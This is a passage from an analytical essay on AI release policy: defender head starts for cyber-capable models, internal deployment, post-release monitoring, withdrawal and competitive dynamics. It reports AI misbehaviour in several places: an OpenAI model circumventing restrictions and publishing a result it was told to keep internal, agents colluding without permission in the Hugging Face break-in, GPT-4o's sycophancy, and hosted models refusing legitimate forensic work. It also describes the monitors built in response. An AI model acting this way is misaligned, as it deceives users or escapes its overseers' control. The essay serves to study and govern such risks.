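The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily inspected data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on its code.

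Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check the reports. But if earlier models could find most of the flaws, attackers with access to those models could too, so keeping Mythos Preview private protected the public less than the totals suggest.

### Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for a few

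On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Claude Fable 5 and a second release, Claude Mythos 5, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asked Fable 5 for help with certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the service automatically passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. (Three days later the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, for almost three weeks.)

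Anthropic could therefore give the public most of the model's abilities without giving everyone the most dangerous ones. It made the filter "deliberately more conservative" at first, so some legitimate scientists and security workers also got the weaker model. It expected such mistakes to become rarer as testing continued. A developer can adjust a filter like this only while it hosts the model.

The arrangement covers misuse that Anthropic could identify in advance. A filter for hacking requests does not prevent harms that arise from ordinary conversations or office work.

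### Early access as a game

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long a head start should last. The game has three players: a laboratory with a new model, a defender who repairs software, and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it. Until then, the attacker uses the previous model. The laboratory can also give the new model to both at once or to neither.

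The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws in the same software, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11% of users then install the patch each week, so it takes nine weeks to protect everyone. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw it fixes. An attack does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and two-thirds of a unit if a third of users have.

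The chance of completing a step in a given week depends on the model. Nobody has measured these chances, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts and estimate them from published test results. The panel gave an attacker using Mythos Preview a 26% chance per week of turning a known flaw into an exploit, compared with 14% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. A step with a 26% chance takes 1/0.26 weeks on average, or about 3.8. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives the following averages, if the attacker doesn't use the patch as a guide:

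| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. When only the defender gets it, the patch comes out first. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker, rather than from better models in general.

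The solution method finds each side's best move in the final week, then in the week before, and so on back to the start. Repeating this for every possible head start, with a penalty to the laboratory of 0.05 units for each week of delay, gave a best head start of 24 weeks for Mythos Preview and two flaws. Compared with an immediate release to everyone, this head start improved the defender's result by 3.48 units and made attacks about a fifth less frequent, with a total delay penalty of 1.2 units.

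The researchers also tested how much the answer depended on the panel's estimates. For each of four successive model releases, they randomly varied the estimated chances 150 times within the range of the panel's disagreement. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95% of the trials, with the highest share for Mythos Preview.

Every trial used the same rules, so those percentages don't measure how likely early access is to work in reality. The trials also involved only one flaw, for which the typical best head start after Mythos Preview was 12 weeks, not 24. The researchers chose how heavily to penalize delay, and a heavier penalty shortens the best head start. The game therefore supports giving defenders some head start more strongly than it supports any particular length.

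### What the game leaves out

In the game, the attacker can't get a comparable model until the laboratory releases one, because nobody leaks or steals the new model and no other company builds an equivalent. The game also has only one defender, whereas real patches come from thousands of organisations, many of them short of staff. And the laboratory can't release a model with safeguards, which Anthropic did with Fable 5. If Fable 5's filter worked, defenders kept their head start in hacking ability after the public release in June, even though that release came sooner than either 12 or 24 weeks.

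Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds the possibility that attackers find a substitute. A head start succeeds only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model from anywhere, and before the public release. Commey calculates the probability of this as:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's example uses assumed values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, which mean that defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. A head start of 168 days then succeeds 58% of the time. If attackers need only four months on average, the same 168 days succeeds 42% of the time, and even an unlimited head start succeeds only 45%.

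Commey also compares early access with other policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release of open weights with safeguards gave the best result in 44% of them, a head start followed by open release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares changed a great deal when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions, so they don't show which policy is usually best. In the comparison, though, early access looks less dominant when attackers have other sources and public access helps more defenders.

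### How quickly others catch up

Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers without access to a closed model would not have to wait long for an open-weight substitute. AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, including Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On a wider set of tests, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

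A 24-week head start lasts five and a half months, so an open-weight equivalent could appear before it ends. Mythos Preview may have been harder to match than most models because it was so far ahead of the trend. But less than five months after Anthropic announced it, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. Astra had safeguards, but its release shows that a competitor can build a very capable model within the recommended period.

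Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, at advertised prices. These figures exclude the staff and access an attacker would need, but at about a dollar per attempt, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

In Landolt and colleagues' game, attacks depended most on how quickly the defender could write and test patches, which fits Anthropic's report that patching had become the bottleneck. Paying for more people to check and install repairs may therefore protect the public more than adding weeks to a head start of only a few months. Commey suggests tying early access to specific results, such as tested patches and the share of important systems they protect. Developers could then tell whether defenders had used the head start, which they can't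 learn from its length alone.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Some employees at the leading AI companies doubt that anyone outside should get access to their newest models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release such models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted to stop training new models.

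According to the same report, people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. This is the most closed option, because outsiders never get access to the model. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

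Mills relied mostly on anonymous sources, so outsiders can't tell how many of the thousands of employees share these views. But the Hugging Face break-in in July had already supported Anthropic's point by showing that a model can damage another company even when the public can't use it. The agents responsible ran mainly on an internal research model whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, and they had begun working together without permission.

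The incident also revealed a drawback of restricted access, because safeguards meant to stop attackers slowed down a victim. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse. The team first tried commercial models, whose developers it did not name, but they refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The team then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, but advised defenders to have a tested model of their own ready for emergencies.

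Internal use carries other risks because companies give these models important work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that a faulty or compromised model could distort safety research, put weaknesses into the company's code, or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Outsiders usually can't see these problems, whereas users of a public model can notice and report them.

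Charnock and colleagues list what companies should disclose about a model's abilities, uses, safeguards and oversight. They give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds them?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of the public models?
- What safeguards does the company use?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

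They propose a new report whenever a company significantly changes how it uses such models, and at least every 90 days. The company would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors. This would be more useful than relying on the safety documents that accompany new products, since a model that never becomes a product may never have any.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company's report is true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since they also expect companies to be reluctant to disclose weak safeguards. Outside inspection would help. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the research organisation METR access to its most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

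Even with full disclosure, internal use teaches a developer little about effects on society. Watching a few thousand engineers use a chatbot will not show whether schoolchildren become dependent on it. If the company later decides to release the model, it will still face most of the uncertainty it started with.

### Who decides who gets in

All the restricted options leave important decisions to the developer, which may use them to protect its own position. Crootof objected in 2019 that restriction can concentrate control in a few hands. Commey adds that a company earns money from controlling access whether or not the control protects anyone, so it may restrict a model more than is good for society. It may also publish weights too freely if this attracts customers to its other products and others suffer the harm.

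Shevlane replies that publishing the weights gives people freedom without giving them power over how others use the technology. Someone who downloads a surveillance tool can use it, but can't stop an employer from using it too. The employer will probably benefit more, because employees have no authority to monitor their boss. Structured access could even limit the powerful, for example if a developer refused to sell to a government that wanted to use AI for political repression.

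This is a good argument against assuming that open weights make everyone equal, but it is weaker as a defence of letting companies decide, and Shevlane doesn't use it that way. He wants governments or independent bodies to set standards for who gets which abilities, and suggests a shared organisation that could host models and make these decisions for many developers. Whittlestone and Ovadya likewise think established procedures could stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep research to themselves.

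Project Glasswing had no such body. Anthropic selected the participants, and most of the launch partners were large American technology companies. Anthropic had a good reason to choose them, since their software runs on billions of devices, but this choice left out most of the world's defenders. Limiting access to a small group also makes the results harder to judge. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that the public can't tell whether such a model reduces the total work of keeping software secure or just shifts more of it to the people who maintain the code.

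Companies can give more people access to a capability without releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies the identity of security workers before giving them stronger tools, and the company planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes different terms for different groups. Start-ups that protect infrastructure would get early access and financial support, a large number of independent researchers would get monitored access to hacking tools, and a smaller, trusted group of key defenders would quickly try out new AI abilities for reducing software flaws and detecting threats. A larger group makes leaks more likely, but it also brings in people who know software that the biggest companies never look at.

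Even a fair admissions process can exclude useful people when nobody knows what a model will do to society. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer that chooses researchers by field of expertise may miss unexpected contributions. A company worried about hacking, for example, will naturally invite security experts, but a teacher or psychiatrist might be the first to notice a different kind of harm. It would therefore be sensible to reserve some places for people whose usefulness the company can't yet explain.

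## Monitoring after release and withdrawing a system

A developer that has tested a model and chosen its first users still doesn't know how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Tests can show that a failure is rare, but a rare failure can still happen every day in a service with millions of users. The developer needs ways to notice and stop harm after release.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

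Suppose testers hold 10,000 independent conversations with a model and see no failures. If the model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 300 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the testers would need about three million conversations without a failure.

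Even this limit depends on good testing. If testers overlook half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the 10,000 conversations are variations on only 100 situations, they may reveal little more than 100 conversations would, and the limit could be as high as 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons why they may not. People use a general-purpose model in more ways than testers can try, and some users deliberately look for weaknesses. Some failures occur only when the model interacts with other software or organisations. A model may behave well because it recognises a test. Some harms also take months to develop.

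A model can also become more dangerous after release, as programmers find ways to make it do more. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. Automated agents that used to stall every hour become practical, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country. The company's original tests would not have covered this.

Engineers in other fields do not treat a safety assessment as final. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety engineering as a process that never reaches certainty and should continue after a product goes on sale.

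### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the mistake in detail. Willison (2025) compared the explanation to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

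OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
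- Safety tests, which could block a launch, concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style.

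None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, though Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The tests gave good results, but a few experts were uneasy. OpenAI launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

This failure was common, so a larger sample would not have helped OpenAI detect it. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model to be liked. When a company uses the same signal for training and testing, the test will tend to miss failures caused by flaws in that signal.

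OpenAI watched early use of the update for two days and recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. Late that night it reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one because it had expected users to notice little. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour.

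OpenAI also learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Sycophancy does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone writing code, so this change in use alone had made the same fault more dangerous.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a failure that the company caught at a much earlier stage. It involved the model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that spring. OpenAI had designed the model to work for very long periods without help. During limited, monitored internal use, the model sometimes kept looking for a way around a restriction where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behavior.

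The company paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed. It found that the model tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them. It also built a monitor that examines the steps of a task together, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

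OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

This is OpenAI's own account of a small test, and replaying old failures can't show whether the model will find new ones. But the first stage of access was clearly useful, because OpenAI learned about the problem from a limited group of staff, whereas it had learned about GPT-4o's sycophancy from the public.

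### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and its sister company X Corp. offers it on the social network X. On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit images on X with Grok, including images other people had posted. Within days, users were turning ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Many did so through Grok's account on X, which replies in public threads.

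The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the centre examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced. The estimate for children therefore rests on about 100 images in the sample, which is enough for a reasonable estimate if the researchers judged ages correctly.

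The danger was foreseeable, since Kapoor and colleagues had used fake sexual images as a worked example almost two years earlier. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the companies' preparations. The Office's investigators found that xAI had considered sexual exploitation and blackmail in a privacy assessment, but had rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk because of its safeguards. The company had planned for a few bad actors whose accounts it could close, but had not considered that large numbers of people might misuse the tool.

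xAI also carried out no separate assessment of Grok's public account, because the account processed no new kinds of data. The Canadian investigators disagreed, since a sexual image does more harm when it appears in a public thread. X Corp. had assessed an older image model and did not update that assessment for the new one until March 2026. X also had to publish yearly risk reports under European law. None of its three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

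The companies had therefore predicted the type of harm but badly underestimated its scale. They could probably have estimated it better by asking a few hundred people to try to misuse the button before launch.

X Corp. started its crisis protocol on December 28, and X Corp. and xAI began searching for illegal images and removing them. xAI did not block requests for such images to Grok's public account until January 8, when it also limited image generation there to paying subscribers. It extended the block to Grok's other versions on January 14. The Canadian investigators considered this too slow. At the rate estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images. xAI could have switched off image editing on the first day and restored it once the filters worked.

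X Corp. said its measures had roughly halved violations, but did not say how many there had been. The organisation AI Forensics found a larger drop in the share of sampled images that showed people in minimal clothing, from more than half in late December to almost 10% in mid-January. But some versions of Grok still produced sexual images of real people after the restrictions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok did so even when told that the people had not consented.

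Regulators responded quickly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews, then opened a formal investigation on January 12. A nationwide restriction on Grok took effect in Malaysia the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). On January 26, the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks, in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

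Their decisions have taken far longer. In February, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X under investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in mid-October the regulator was still gathering evidence and had made no provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European case was also unresolved in early December.

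Canada's privacy commissioner finished his investigation in five months. He found that both companies had broken the law and recommended that they suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend it, but promised quarterly reports and independent audits. His office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) explains that he has no power to issue orders.

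Only the companies could have stopped the images in the first days, unless a government was willing to block the whole service. A developer therefore can't count on regulators to make up for its lack of a plan.

### A working procedure

O'Brien and colleagues adapted such a plan from the way security teams respond to cyberattacks. The company prepares before release, monitors the system, acts when something goes wrong, and then repairs the system and learns from the incident. They call the possible actions deployment corrections and sort them into five kinds. The voice-cloning company could use all of them:

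| Correction | Example at the voice-cloning company |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Close suspicious accounts, or serve only approved customers such as hospitals |
| Limit how often people use the system | Cap the number of recordings each customer can make in a day |
| Remove a feature | Stop copying new voices but let customers keep using existing ones |
| Forbid a use | Ban the use of cloned voices in telephone calls |
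| Shut the system down | Withdraw the service until an outside reviewer approves its return |

Having several options makes it easier to act early. A manager who can only leave the service running or close it will tend to wait for conclusive evidence, but setting a daily cap needs much less justification.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest repeating the safety tests after release, scanning requests and outputs for signs of misuse, and following user complaints, news reports and incident databases. Their plan leaves out slow social effects. To detect those, the voice company would need figures from outside its service, such as banks' losses to voice fraud, the number of jobs for voice actors, and surveys of how much people trust recordings. It should start collecting them before the launch as a baseline. It should also measure harm separately from user satisfaction, since users liked the sycophantic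 version of GPT-4o.

Only customers can use a complaint form inside a product, but the people harmed may not be customers. Some people depicted in Grok's images may not have had an account on X, and a parent who gets a fraudulent call in a cloned voice has probably never heard of the company that made the software. Both need a public address to write to and a person who answers. Employees also need a way to raise concerns, and some should have the authority to stop a release or withdraw a system. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. If OpenAI had given its expert testers similar authority, they might have held back the GPT-4o update for a few days with little disruption.

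The company should set the trigger for a pause before release, as it does with capability thresholds. At 10 million recordings a month, the voice company's limit of one fraudulent recording per 100,000 is about three cases a day. If the fraud rate doubles, the company will see about seven cases a day, but a day with seven cases would also occur by chance once or twice a month. Over a week, it will see about 47 cases instead of 23, which is very unlikely to be chance. A weekly count is therefore a better trigger than a daily one.

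If the company makes only 100,000 recordings a month, the same doubling means two cases instead of one, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. A small first stage limits the damage but makes rare harms harder to detect. Victims may report fraud weeks later or not at all, so the company should be ready to act on earlier signs, such as one account copying the voices of dozens of elderly people's relatives.

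Some corrections have to be automatic. For example, a filter has to block instructions for a weapon immediately, before people could meet to decide. People still need the power to pause a system when no preset trigger has been reached, because triggers can cover only harms that someone anticipated.

Vaccine trials offer a useful rule for deciding when to resume the release of a withdrawn system. If a volunteer falls ill, either the manufacturer or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to continue, and regulators review its advice. Pausing a trial is therefore easier than restarting it. Restarting can also be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 vaccine trials.

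The developer should keep the previous version ready to run and practise switching to it. OpenAI set a good example in its response to the GPT-4o problem by making a quick partial fix on the first night and then fully returning to the old version. If the old version has the same fault, the developer has to remove a feature or close the service instead.

Withdrawal also becomes harder as more people depend on a system. Microsoft shut down its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented scientific facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products relied on either. They recommend that developers arrange substitutes with customers in advance, especially where an interruption could endanger someone, and that contracts give developers the right to restrict the system. The voice company could close its service to everyone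 except the patients who speak through it.

When a developer changes or withdraws a system, customers need to know what has changed and what to use instead. Other developers need to know whether their models may have the same fault, and government agencies may be able to help contain the damage. A public explanation, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, lets outsiders judge the repair and competitors avoid the same mistake.

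### Incident reporting

Shared records of incidents let people learn from failures at other companies. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI and for clear ways to raise concerns within companies. They think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that developers often need reminders of known problems as much as new research.

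The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor makes cases easy to find, but its entries can be misleading. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026) refers to "mandated corrective actions", but the Canadian commissioner had no power to mandate anything. A developer who relied on the entry would think the regulator had forced a repair.

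Such monitors also record an incident only after it becomes public. If OpenAI had not disclosed the failures of its long-running model, none of them would have included those failures. Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents, but useful reporting also has to cover near misses. Each report should state when the company first noticed the problem, when it acted, and what evidence shows that the repair worked. With this information, anyone could have seen the eleven-day gap in the Grok case without a five-month investigation.

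### What nobody can take back

This procedure works only while the developer controls access, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with open weights from their plan.

A developer can't recall a published method either. A long-running OpenAI model found a better technique while working on a public competition to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI had told the model to share the result only inside the company, but it posted the technique on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from a rival company's AI model. The technique was harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread just as fast.

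A company can delete an image from its own site, but it cannot delete the copies that people have saved or undo decisions they made on a chatbot's advice. OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, but some users may already have acted on what it told them.

Habits are even harder to reverse, because withdrawing the system can do harm. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year may be worse off if it suddenly disappears, even if the company should never have encouraged the attachment. A school that has stopped teaching a skill because software does the work can't make up the lost lessons in a week. Withdrawing the system gradually, with plenty of notice, may be safer than shutting it down abruptly. The developer also has a reason to look for signs of dependence in the first weeks, while users can still stop easily.

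### Experimenting on the public

A company that releases a system to find out what it does is, in effect, experimenting on its users. Medical researchers who experiment on people normally need the participants' consent, approval from an independent committee, and rules for stopping early. Most software companies need none of these to change a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

OpenAI defends gradual release on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. OpenAI is right that testing has this limit. Even if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate under those test conditions is still about 3 in 10,000. Keeping a useful system private also deprives people of its benefits, and people who never had access can't complain about what they missed.

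The defence is much weaker when a company could have learned the same thing safely. Grok's developer could have learned that people would misuse a button for editing strangers' photographs before users made millions of sexualised images with it. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes a complaint that the safeguards should have been there "at the outset, not after the fact".

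OpenAI's plan to try some updates on volunteers first is better than updating everyone unannounced, provided the volunteers know what might go wrong. But volunteers can't consent for other people the release might harm, such as the woman in a photograph or the parent who answers a fraudulent call. Where a release endangers people who haven't consented, the developer should have protections working before the first stage begins. It should also let an independent board see the results and pause the release, as in a vaccine trial.

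## Keeping to a norm when competitors do not

Even if a developer tests a model carefully and holds it back, the public may get an equivalent from someone else. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019, but two students published a close copy in that time. Open-weight models now match the best closed ones within months. One cautious organisation may therefore delay public access only briefly.

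Other developers may go ahead with a release because they think it will do good, or because they expect to profit from it even if it does harm. Better evidence can persuade developers who are mistaken about the effects to hold back, but not those who would accept the harm for the profit.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can do something that affects everyone. Each member wants the common good and acts if its own estimate of the benefit is positive. Since every estimate contains some error, the most optimistic member decides for all. The curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

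Suppose several developers could each release the same capability, and its true value to society is −1 in some unit. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly releases the capability if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 16%. If N developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

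P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Developers | Chance of a wrongful release | Average of the most optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.2 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.5 |

Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless, and the estimates are correct on average. The harm happens because the highest estimate decides.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The unilateralist's curse is most serious for irreversible actions like this one, including publishing a model's weights.

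The formula probably overestimates the danger for AI companies, because their errors are not independent. They run similar tests, read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five developers made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 16%. But whenever one developer was wrong, the others would be too, so none could warn the rest.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If a release is worth +1 and any of five reviewers can veto it, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58% of the time. This is a reason not to copy rocket launches, where every reviewer has a veto, unless a wrongful release would do much more damage than a wrongful refusal.

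### Three remedies and an objection

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do so.

The members can share their evidence and reasoning, which helps when they disagree because some of them lack information. But they may not know who else can act, the information may be dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

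A member can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, as experienced bidders do when they bid below their own estimate. Before releasing a capability, a developer would assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and that everyone else has decided against release. For initiatives whose true values are centred on zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that members should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. With a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of four developers releases something worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while a release worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. Developers cannot measure social value this precisely, but they can ask why nobody else has released a similar capability.

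Finally, members can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. In the example with five developers, a majority would wrongly approve the release only 3% of the time. If a vote is impractical, each developer can try to predict the result. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974 when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

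A vote among the organisations able to build a technology leaves out some of the most cautious ones, because an organisation that thinks the technology is too dangerous may never learn to build it. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this bias, and it would also exclude nearly everyone the release affects.

The main objection is that conformity can suppress good decisions as well as bad ones. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a wider vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that more conformity would make things worse where people are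 already too deferential.

The objection is strong when someone wants to expose wrongdoing, because the people who would vote may have something to hide. An employee who finds that a company has concealed a dangerous test result should not need other AI companies' approval to report it. The objection is weaker for releasing open weights, because a developer that wrongly waits can still publish them later.

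### When the motive is profit

The unilateralist's curse describes a group whose members all want the common good. Companies also want customers, so they may release a model too early even if they all agree about the danger.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to launch a model early, with weak safeguards. If only one launches early, it takes 3 units of business from the other. Each early launch also reduces each company's business by 2 units, because accidents damage trust in the whole industry.

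| | Company B waits | Company B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| Company A launches early | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A and B are each one unit better off launching early, whatever the other does. So both launch early and lose 4 units, although they would have preferred that both wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the AI companies in 2026. Sharing evidence would not help, because neither company is mistaken about anything. They need an agreement that each can check and that leaves whoever breaks it worse off.

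Investment adds to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments can't easily afford a long delay.

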